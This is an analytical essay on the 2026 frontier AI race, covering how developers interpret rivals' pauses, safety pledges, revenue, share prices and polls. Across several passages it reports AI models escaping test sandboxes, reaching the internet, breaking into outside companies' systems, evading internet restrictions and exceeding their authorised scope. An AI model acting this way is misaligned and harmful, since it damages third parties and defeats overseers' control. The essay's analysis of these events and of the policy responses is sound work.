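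OpenAI also admitted faults in how it had trained and supervised the models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the investigation found evidence that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* says that OpenAI teams saw misaligned activity in late May and failed to raise the alarm. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that the company promised to isolate its test environments better, restrict internet access, control access to its models more tightly and use more computing power to monitor their reasoning.

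OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own records. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic said in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It encouraged other AI companies to do similar reviews.

Anthropic acted quickly once it started looking. It began its review on 23 July, suspended all its cybersecurity tests that day, identified the three incidents by 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. But the earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months.

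Anthropic blamed the test set-up more than OpenAI did. *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that the company attributed the models' internet access to a "configuration error". The models mistakenly acted as if they were still inside a simulation. An outside partner was involved in the tests, but Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

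Senator Bernie Sanders wrote in a letter that Meta also reported, after an internal review, that its models had escaped its control in a similar way. Thezvi reproduces the letter in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

### Dangerous technology or careless testing?

The two companies' explanations imply different things for rivals. If a configuration error was the whole problem, a competitor with better-run tests learns little about its own models. But if models will get around controls to complete a task, every developer training similar models should raise its estimate of the danger.

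Both kinds of explanation can be self-serving. A company that blames the test set-up implies it can fix the problem and carry on, while one that blames the technology spreads the responsibility across the industry and gives its competitors a reason to slow down. OpenAI's account is fairly credible because it includes admissions that help neither argument much, especially that staff had missed warning signs. OpenAI also brought in outsiders. The security company CrowdStrike helped check what the models had done, and METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research published independent reports.

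The disclosures were still incomplete. Forlini (2026) pointed out what OpenAI hadn't revealed in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Rivals should also give OpenAI limited credit for making the incident public, since an attack on another company would have been hard to keep quiet. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, so it probably had more choice about disclosing them, although any of the organisations it notified could have gone public first.

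The Anthropic incidents aren't purely a matter of careless testing either. A configuration error can explain how the models reached the internet, and their mistaken belief that they were in a simulation can explain why they attacked. But together these facts show that a capable model can do real damage without intending to leave a test. Any developer that trains models to attack simulated systems faces this danger, though the incidents don't show that the models would knowingly disobey.

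Similar incidents at several companies are better evidence about the technology than one company's accident. Suppose a rival thinks the OpenAI incident is equally likely to reflect an industry-wide problem or one peculiar to OpenAI. The rival also thinks a review at another company would find something similar 80% of the time if the problem is industry-wide, and 20% of the time if it isn't. Anthropic's disclosure would then raise the probability of an industry-wide problem to 80%, and Meta's would raise it to 94% if the reviews were independent.

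Poor testing could still explain an industry-wide problem. If most companies isolate their tests badly, they will all have incidents, and they could all reduce the danger without slowing model development. The burst of disclosures also makes the trend look more sudden than it was. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, noted that Anthropic was the second major AI company to disclose such an incident in July. Anthropic's incidents had begun in April, and it found them only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

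After the summer, none of these companies had a strong claim to be the safe one. OpenAI had missed warning signs for weeks, and Anthropic had missed a break-in for months. Developers that accept this have less reason to rush ahead on the grounds that they are safer than their rivals, which is the effect Tan describes. But a developer could still persuade itself that it should win by focusing on the difference between a model that broke out of a test and a test that was not properly closed off.

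### Did the break-ins suggest that developers would stop?

Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, Axios reported. He later said the company might have to pace development to give society time to prepare. A rival could reasonably conclude that OpenAI was more willing to slow down than it had seemed in the spring.

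But other evidence showed that a frightened developer can still be moving quickly. In August, thezvi wrote that OpenAI was consciously slowing development, but that Altman still intended to release its next model, Astra, soon. By early September, according to Axios, OpenAI was announcing that it had built an automated research intern and that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had proved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. Neither result shows that OpenAI had ignored the accident, because much of the work may have come before it.

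The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thought the danger was now high enough for a developer to stop alone. In a statement quoted by thezvi, he said it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a leading AI company. He denied that the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, because if one stopped, it would be easier for the others to stop. He added that his conclusion depended on how dangerous the situation was. Thezvi didn't agree that the danger had reached that point, but was much less confident of this than he had been two weeks earlier.

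Irving's reasoning resembles the calculation with the doubled hazard, in which a firm will stop first with less confidence that its rival will follow. But the required confidence never falls to zero in the model, because a firm that stops still loses something if its rival never does. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", arguing that China wouldn't. Someone who thinks a rival will almost certainly not stop can accept that the technology has become more dangerous and still want to continue.

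### GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's missed revenue target

Commercial setbacks can change how a developer behaves in the race, even though they don't make the technology more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 model had a weak debut in late 2026. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times said that OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter. The report relied mainly on unnamed sources, although OpenAI's finance chief had put the figure at close to $50 billion at the end of September.

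Even basic facts about a rival's finances can be uncertain. In late September, Axios, also citing unnamed sources, had reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. The finance chief's remark makes the lower figure more believable, but a competitor relying on the September report would have greatly overestimated OpenAI's strength.

The shortfall is evidence about OpenAI's *ability* to continue. The company has signed up for about $750 billion of computing power by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that would be nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its annualized revenue. It also recently cut the size of a funding round. But OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it is in no immediate danger of dropping out.

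In the short term, the shortfall probably puts more pressure on OpenAI to release something better quickly, because the company hopes to go public in 2027 and its investors have become more worried about its finances. Anthropic has raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever.

Heavy obligations can also make a risky plan look attractive. In an invented example, a careful release would certainly earn a company 60, while a rushed one has a 30% chance of earning 100 and otherwise earns nothing. A company without debts should choose the careful release. If it owes 80, the careful release leaves its owners with nothing, while the rushed one gives them a 30% chance of keeping 20. OpenAI isn't in this position now because it has cash reserves, but further disappointments would bring it closer.

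OpenAI's plans look more like those of a company under pressure than one retreating from the race. It was preparing a wider rollout of advertising, which it had postponed during the code red a year earlier, and models for new markets such as cybersecurity. Hindustan Times doesn't report that OpenAI cancelled orders for computing power or cut research, which would be stronger evidence that it was losing the ability or the will to race. The newspaper doesn't report shortened safety tests either, so the claim that OpenAI will now take more risks is still a prediction.

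However, a company under financial pressure might be more willing to join a general slowdown. If everyone stopped, OpenAI could save money without losing ground to Anthropic. Disappointing sales might also be a sign that better models add less profit than developers had expected. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, if each firm's gain from its own progress falls from 0.5 to 0.3 while the hazard stays at 1, the odds needed for a joint stop fall from 0.096 to about 0.039. One weak model is poor evidence that these gains have fallen across the industry, especially since OpenAI's sales had surged after it launched GPT-6 in September.

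Rivals' reactions depend on what they think GPT-6.2 reveals about OpenAI's research. *Information Hazards in AI Races* explains that a developer that overestimates a rival may invest too much in capability at the expense of safety. A disappointing model could therefore reassure OpenAI's competitors. But a company's public products can lag well behind its internal ones, as OpenAI's announcement of the mathematical proof had shown only months before. A competitor that eased off because GPT-6.2 sold badly would be betting that OpenAI had nothing better internally.

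## Have rivals believed the promises to stop and the pauses of 2026?

Rivals should learn more about a developer's intentions from its promises and pauses, which it chooses, than from its accidents or weak sales. But by early December 2026, no leading developer had clearly slowed down because a rival had done so first, and OpenAI was still saying that it didn't know what standards its competitors followed. One reason is that the companies' written promises had escape clauses, and the strictest of them lasted less than three years.

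### Promises with a way out

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

A rival can't rely on this promise, because OpenAI decides whether the rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to AGI. Amodei's forecast at Davos came close to meeting the promise's condition, yet OpenAI competed with Anthropic all year. That doesn't prove OpenAI broke its word, since it may have doubted the forecast or thought it was ahead. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that he personally believed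 the company had already reached AGI, which would mean no rival could get there first.

The charter would have OpenAI stop when a rival is about to win, but rivals most want to know whether OpenAI would stop if they stopped.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has let the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, judge that relaxing its safeguards doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

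The successful copiers in Fernández Domingos and Han's simulations matched a rival's restraint as well as its recklessness. OpenAI's clause lets the company loosen its safeguards after a rival does, but doesn't commit it to slow down after a rival slows down.

Anthropic made a firmer pledge in 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised to pause training if its safety measures couldn't keep up with its models, but dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

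Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Chris Painter of METR replied in the same article that the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm if there was no fixed point at which development must halt.

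Anthropic's reason correctly describes the incentives in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops alone is still exposed to its rival's disaster. But competitors were already racing in 2023, when the pledge was written for that situation, and it is no use there if it lapses whenever they continue. Leading American developers are seldom far ahead of one another, so the new condition will rarely require Anthropic to pause.

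There is little evidence of an audience cost. Anthropic completed the largest public offering on record nine months later, so investors weren't put off. *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic sobre riscos* (2026) reports that safety researchers resigned from both Anthropic and OpenAI, but they accused the whole industry of racing towards superintelligence without adequate controls. A rival watching this would learn that Anthropic could withdraw a safety promise and still raise money.

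### The pauses from August to November

After the summer's break-ins, developers began pausing some of their work, though no written promise required it. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

| Date | What stopped | What continued | Who outside could check | What rivals did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | RL on models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned RL run, until 28 August | Smaller training runs, evaluations and customer products | OpenAI named nobody | Anthropic, which had just said it needed no pause, disclosed partial halts on 31 August |
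| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Cybersecurity tests with outside partners and riskier RL environments, for several weeks | Training outside those environments | Testing partners could see that their tests had stopped, but not the training | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and internal tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models | METR and Redwood Research had reviewed some internal systems, but hadn't verified later repairs | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September |
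| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on other models, including GPT-6.2 | Anyone could see that the release didn't happen, but not why | Google released four Gemini 4 models by 18 November |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks; general release of new frontier models | Smaller-scale research and existing products | Amodei's paragraph on the delay names nobody | OpenAI called for shared limits the same day |

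OpenAI gave the fullest account of what it had stopped. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that after the Hugging Face incident it had also halted research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored these one by one. On 18 August, many jobs involving Astra, its next model, were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

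Some of OpenAI's expenses were permanent. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Brockman later said that the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. These expenses and delays make it less likely that OpenAI staged the pause for publicity.

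The August pause still gave rivals little reason to slow down. Four days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had said that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies had swapped their usual roles, and that neither was stopping. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI had said all along that it would eventually release Astra. It released the model 16 days after announcing the pause.

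Anthropic described its own halts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It halted after finding break-ins by its own models, so the halts are not good evidence that it was following OpenAI.

OpenAI's September stop was broader but shorter. It began after an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found ways to reach the live internet that the company hadn't known about. It fixed these gaps and resumed work after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

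The timing of OpenAI's disclosures made it hard for rivals to respond to these pauses. OpenAI seems to have announced the two-week August pause only after it ended. It announced the September stop within five days, but didn't disclose the 1 October restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that slowed down to match OpenAI could have stayed slow for three weeks after OpenAI restarted. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can't restart, but when developers can, late news of a restart gives rivals another reason not to match a pause.

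Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was easier to observe and probably more expensive. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes OpenAI's decision to concerns raised by its researchers. OpenAI lost an autumn release, and its revenue was flat over the following two months. But businesses are reluctant to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a company with no interest in restraint might have held the model back too.

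OpenAI's pauses all followed alarming behaviour by its own models. In an earlier case, which it described on 20 July, OpenAI had paused internal access to a model that kept looking for ways out of its test environment. The pauses are fairly good evidence that OpenAI will stop for days or weeks when it is frightened, but not that it would stop because Anthropic had stopped.

### Two accounts of Anthropic's delay

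Anthropic's pretraining delay is the best test of whether a pause can change rivals' beliefs, because the company said no incident had forced the delay and announced roughly when it would end. It is also the only pause that Anthropic described to two audiences.

The first account came in the prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October for its share offering. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that the company had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft. The company warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

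In his essay five weeks later, Amodei wrote that the delay lasted at least six weeks, from November to January, and added a second purpose for it, improving the model's alignment. He presented the lost time as evidence of responsibility, whereas the prospectus had listed it among the risks.

The two documents may describe the same delay. Anthropic could already have decided in October to postpone a run planned for November. Its rivals would then have had five weeks to learn of the decision before the essay, which added little except the dates and the aim of better alignment. But the newspaper's account reads as if the pause had already ended, in which case the November delay was a second one and Anthropic lost more than ten weeks in total. A single delay seems more likely, because Amodei wanted to show how much his company had given up and would have had good reason to mention both.

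The dates also limit how much of the delay anyone could have seen when Amodei announced it in the essay of 30 November. If the delay was exactly six weeks and was to end in January, pretraining must have been due to start between 20 and 30 November, so Anthropic would have been at most ten days behind schedule. A longer delay could have begun earlier in November. Either way, the announcement gave rivals largely a promise about the following weeks.

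The prospectus is in some ways the more credible document, since a company can be sued for misleading investors in one. But fear of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every conceivable risk, so the warning that pauses might hurt Anthropic doesn't mean its executives expected this one to. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not pace development on its own and was playing down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He also thought its main business plan was to use its models to build better ones. A competitor that had read this would have been surprised by a voluntary delay, unless it concluded that Anthropic lost little by delaying.

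### The case that the delay was costly

The lost time matters more the faster Anthropic was moving. At the doubled pace METR had estimated, six weeks of lost progress equals about twelve weeks at the previous year's pace. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival was three months, which is at the long end for American developers, the delay would use up nearly half of it.

Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that Anthropic was also transferring more than 100 specialists to security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved, and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. A hundred people are only about 2% of its roughly 5,300 employees, but researchers who can work on a leading model are scarce, so the loss to capability work was probably larger than that percentage suggests.

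Anthropic was giving up sales too. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had paused launches of new frontier models. Anthropic had told investors in its draft prospectus that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a newly trained frontier model to help improve the capabilities of future ones.

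None of Anthropic's published commitments clearly required the delay. Since February, its policy had allowed it to keep going in a close race, and Amodei described the race as close. A pause that a developer could have avoided without breaking a promise is better evidence of what it wants than a pause its rules require.

### The case that it was cheap

Nobody outside Anthropic has seen the original schedule, and if the original date was never realistic, the company gave up nothing by delaying. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post reproducing Amodei's announcement, a reader called Archimedes asked whether the company might just have finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

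Even if the date was real, the chips didn't have to sit idle. Anthropic has committed to pay for most of its computing power even if it goes unused, and earlier in the year the company had struggled to serve all its customers. Chips reserved for pretraining could run existing products, which earn money, or test new ideas at a smaller scale. According to Amodei, the smaller-scale work would recover much less than all of the lost time, but if it recovered a third, the net delay would have been four weeks.

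Anthropic also had a strong product to sell in the meantime. It had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace. In his article on the prospectus, thezvi judged it clearly the best model available. A developer loses less by pausing just after a successful launch, when customers aren't yet waiting for a replacement.

How much a delay weakens Anthropic's position also depends on what its competitors are doing at the time. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. OpenAI's two documented stops add up to only about three and a half weeks, though it held some work back for longer. If Dearnaley is roughly right, Anthropic could delay and keep its position against OpenAI, but not necessarily against Google.

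Anthropic is unlikely to have faked the pause outright. Many employees would have known the company was still pretraining, and one of them could have told a journalist. As a third commenter, Afterimage, pointed out, Anthropic would have risked its reputation for a very small gain. Rivals have more reason to doubt how much Anthropic gave up. The staff transfers and paused launches suggest the loss was real, but Anthropic could recover or redirect enough that rivals should credit it with losing less than six full weeks.

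Afterimage expected Amodei to be honest about pauses until the last few months before superintelligence, when cheating could decide the race. An executive who intended to cheat then would want a good reputation beforehand, much as the established firm in Kreps and Wilson's model fights early competitors to discourage later ones. Keeping a six-week promise in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do when it believed it was about to win.

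### What the share price can show

Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 on 30 November, up 15.9% on the day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise makes it unlikely that investors regarded the essay as a commercial disaster, but it does not show that they liked the delay or thought it harmless.

But it can't isolate the effect of the delay. Suppose the delay made investors value the company 3% less, while the day's other news made them value it 19.5% more. The shares would still have risen by about 16%. That other news included Amodei's proposals for legislation, which investors may have expected to restrain competitors. Attentive investors might also have read about the delay in the October prospectus, in which case the price already reflected its cost before trading began.

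The shares were also volatile. They started at $83 on 19 November, fell to $73.85 by 25 November, and recovered to $91.88 at the last close before the essay. That recovery, about 24%, was larger than the rise on the day of the announcement. The shares had traded for less than two weeks, which was too short a time to establish how much they moved on a normal day.

Even if we could measure the delay's effect on the share price perfectly, we still wouldn't know its effect on the race. A delay can cut spending or reassure large customers, making a company more valuable while its rivals catch up. It could also raise the share price if investors expect everyone else to slow down. For a competitor deciding whether to believe Anthropic, the share price is at best evidence that the company could afford the delay.

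The rise in Anthropic's share price may be more useful as evidence about investors. Executives who would like to slow down often fear that investors will punish them. If the shares had fallen by 16%, Altman would have had a good reason to avoid a similar announcement before OpenAI's own public offering. The rise weakens that reason a little. It also makes the next company's pause less informative, because a never-stopping developer can more easily imitate a pause when investors don't punish pauses.

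### Agreeing and slowing down

Rivals had already responded in September, when Amodei published his first essay calling for a slower pace. Musk wrote that "Dario is right" and gave no details. Altman went further and said OpenAI would match one of Anthropic's commitments by giving outside evaluators continuous access. Two days later, he wrote that progress should be slower than it could be, though slowing didn't mean stopping. He added that the companies could begin building trust without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026).

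OpenAI stopped some of its training six days later, in September, but only because its agent had evaded internet restrictions. An observer would therefore be wrong to count the stop as a reply to Amodei, and cannot know whether Altman would have acted on his words without the incident.

Altman and Brockman published an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's on 30 November. They proposed limits on how intelligent AI systems can become relative to people, and said developers could raise these limits as safety methods improve. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future, and that every leading developer should be willing to commit to the same.

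OpenAI's proposal wasn't simply a reply, because the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had presented part of the idea on 22 November, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. He proposed setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Amodei praised the measure in his essay, so the two companies were already discussing each other's proposals before either published.

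Altman and Brockman also gave the most direct evidence of what a rival believed. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports them saying that OpenAI had paused training in September at a "real competitive cost" and was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. They wanted shared standards so that cautious developers wouldn't lose out, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). A company confident in its rivals' restraint would have less need to raise these concerns.

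A developer willing to stop would also say this while waiting for proof that a rival had stopped, and one that would never stop could use it as an excuse to continue. The essay didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it or what would happen if they didn't. OpenAI did give up some advantage by promising to publish its perplexity results, which its competitors could use. But it didn't announce that it would delay a model because Anthropic had delayed one.

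Google's response is harder to interpret. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. All four came before Amodei's second essay, so they can't be a reply to it, but they show that Google kept releasing models after OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Google had its own reason to be careful, since it had admitted on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. It may have judged that its new models were safe enough, and a developer that would join a general halt has no reason to hold back releases before one begins. Hassabis said in January that he thought he would support such a halt, but that has not yet been tested.

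Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had taken a different position in mid-September, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for safety and security reasons. If he meant it, Meta will hold back a model it considers unsafe, whatever others do. That restraint gives Anthropic no reason to think that Meta would pause if Anthropic did.

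If a rival slowed down in response to a pause, it should have changed a plan that outsiders already knew about, and it should be able to give a reason other than its own accidents. None of the replies to the November delay had met both conditions by early December. But only a few days had passed, and a company could postpone a training run for months before anyone outside noticed.

A competitor could believe everything in Amodei's announcement and still not respond, because it saw no point in slowing down for a delay that was due to end in January. It might slow down if it expected Anthropic to keep matching its restraint afterwards, but Amodei didn't offer that. He called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", although he promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely.

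thezvi found no explanation of how Anthropic would recognise that moment. He wanted Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. The answer would be more useful to a rival than another six weeks of delay, because it would reveal what Anthropic wanted to happen after a joint stop. On what Amodei has written so far, Anthropic is probably a developer that would slow down if others slowed down, but might not stop if they stopped.

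Dearnaley thinks this is a reasonable position for someone who trusts his own company more than its competitors. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic stopped alone and a rival took its place, that chance would fall by 20 percentage points. A rival that accepts this reasoning would expect Anthropic to delay while it could stay near the front, and to resume if it was about to fall behind.

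### Does a pause by the leader say more?

A leader that pauses gives away part of its advantage, and is less likely than a struggling company to be hiding a failed training run. But a leader can also pause briefly without losing first place. To compare these effects, suppose two developers in a race are always equally likely to complete the next step, and one developer's pause moves its rival forward one step. The race ends when either has completed all the steps it needs.

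| Position of the developer that pauses | Steps it needs | Steps its rival needs | Chance of winning without the pause | Chance of winning after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps ahead | 3 | 6 | 86% | 77% |
| One step ahead | 3 | 4 | 66% | 50% |
| Level | 3 | 3 | 50% | 31% |
| One step behind | 4 | 3 | 34% | 19% |
| Three steps behind | 6 | 3 | 14% | 6% |

A developer gives up the most by pausing when the race is level. A developer far ahead or far behind loses about 8 percentage points of its chance of winning, while either of two level developers would lose 19 by pausing alone. The developer far behind loses a larger share of its chance, more than half, but that chance was already small. If rivals believe a pause because of what the developer gives up, a narrow leader's pause should persuade them more than a comfortable leader's.

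The November delay is worth taking fairly seriously because the leading companies were only months or weeks apart, so six weeks could have changed who was in front. Anthropic seemed to have the best released model in October, but Google said that Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, ranked first on an index of coding agents, and OpenAI was preparing GPT-6.2. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's August pause, when its most capable model was still unreleased and Anthropic was insisting that it could carry on safely.

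If Anthropic's unreleased models gave it a long lead in November, the delay set it back less than its rivals would have guessed. When a developer that is behind pauses, it may be sincere, but it may also be making an excuse for a late model or trying to get the leader to wait, since it has the most to gain if the leader stops.

The leader's pause also gives laggards less reason to refuse a joint stop, whether or not anyone thinks the leader is sincere, because they catch up while the leader waits. A laggard that pauses first falls further behind, which makes a joint stop easier for the leader to accept but worse for the laggard.

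## How does public opinion change beliefs about who will continue?

Voters, staff, customers and investors can put enough pressure on a developer to make it pause. A rival that sees this pressure building may expect the developer to stop, even if the rival still thinks the developer would rather continue.

The process usually starts when an incident or a demonstration changes how people feel about AI. This changes the consequences a developer can expect if it continues. Legislators may restrict training, and voters may replace those who don't. Researchers may leave, customers may cancel their subscriptions, and investors may sell. Rivals watch all this and revise their forecasts of whether the developer will continue. The process can also stall early, because people may dislike a technology for years without acting against it.

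Public pressure makes a pause harder to interpret. A developer that will never stop for good may still pause to calm its staff, but it will resume once they have calmed down. Rivals therefore learn more from the pause about the staff than about the developer's intentions. But continuing despite strong opposition is good evidence of resolve.

### Why a rival might relax or hurry

In the earlier worked example, racing is worth 8 to developer A and a joint stop is worth 10. A keeps racing because it is only 70% sure that its rival, B, would stop too. Suppose an incident then turns the public against B, and A sees a 40% chance that a new law or a staff revolt will force B to stop, whatever B wants. If A stops, the chance that B also stops is now 82%, which is a 70% chance that B is willing plus a 12% chance that it is unwilling but forced to. Stopping is therefore worth 8.2 to A, slightly more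 than racing.

The value of racing may change too, depending on what happens to A if the public stops B:

| If the public stops B | Value of that outcome to A | Average value of racing | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A races on, no better off than before | 8 | 8.0 | Stop |
| A races on and takes B's customers | 12 | 9.6 | Race |
| The same law stops A | 10 | 8.8 | Race until the law arrives |

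A keeps racing if it values racing alone at more than 8.5. This threshold is only slightly higher than the value it places on racing against B. So the same public anger can lead one rival to stop and another to try to overtake.

If a law would bind both developers, A has less reason to stop first, though it would welcome the law. A might even hurry to finish a model before the law took effect.

### What the polls measure

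Americans wanted AI development to slow down well before the incidents of 2026. In July 2023, 72% of 1,001 voters preferred to slow it down and 8% preferred to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed the poll in his newsletter and saw a gap between elite and popular opinion.

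Later polls also found large majorities for caution, though some questions made caution easy to choose. In a May 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% of respondents said companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, while 23% preferred to advance quickly and accept mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). In December 2025, Fox News gave 1,001 registered voters a harder choice. Its *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that eight in ten wanted a careful approach to manage the risks, and two in ten wanted rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

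Three polls from a single week in September 2026 show how much wording matters. Public First, polling 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September, asked whether to pause AI development to reduce the risks or continue it for the benefits. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, asked whether slowing AI down would be good or bad, without mentioning benefits. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% said good and 13% said bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

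Voters may not have thought through how to slow down and stay ahead of China at the same time. When pollsters make them choose, many pick safety. Swartz (2026) reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that most of the 2,702 registered voters Change Research surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules, even at the risk of losing the lead to China. But according to UA.News, almost half of Trump's voters in the Politico poll said the United States shouldn't let other countries get ahead, even if staying in front meant taking risks. So a rival should be careful about assuming that public support for a pause would last after news that China was about to take the lead.

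Opinion abroad is similar. Public First gave people in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany the same choice. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain.

### Did the July incidents change opinion?

Several pollsters asked in 2026 whether AI was moving too fast. The table combines a baseline from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), two YouGov (2026) polls for *The Economist*, and a September AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

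| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| 29 May–1 June | YouGov | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| 25–27 July | YouGov | 63% | 24% | 2% |
| September | AP-NORC | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The two YouGov polls are the best test, because they used the same question before and after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. They had 1,604 and 1,559 respondents, with margins of error of 3.5 and 3.3 points. The margin of error for the difference is about 4.8 points, so the true change could be between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 3. The incident didn't cause a large immediate jump, but the polls could easily have missed a small one. The July poll was also too early to measure any reaction to Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July.

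YouGov's May and July polls don't show that the break-in reassured people. The share saying "too fast" was 71% in early May and 63% in late July, but the figures aren't comparable because the three answers in the May poll add up to 100%, which leaves no room for people who weren't sure.

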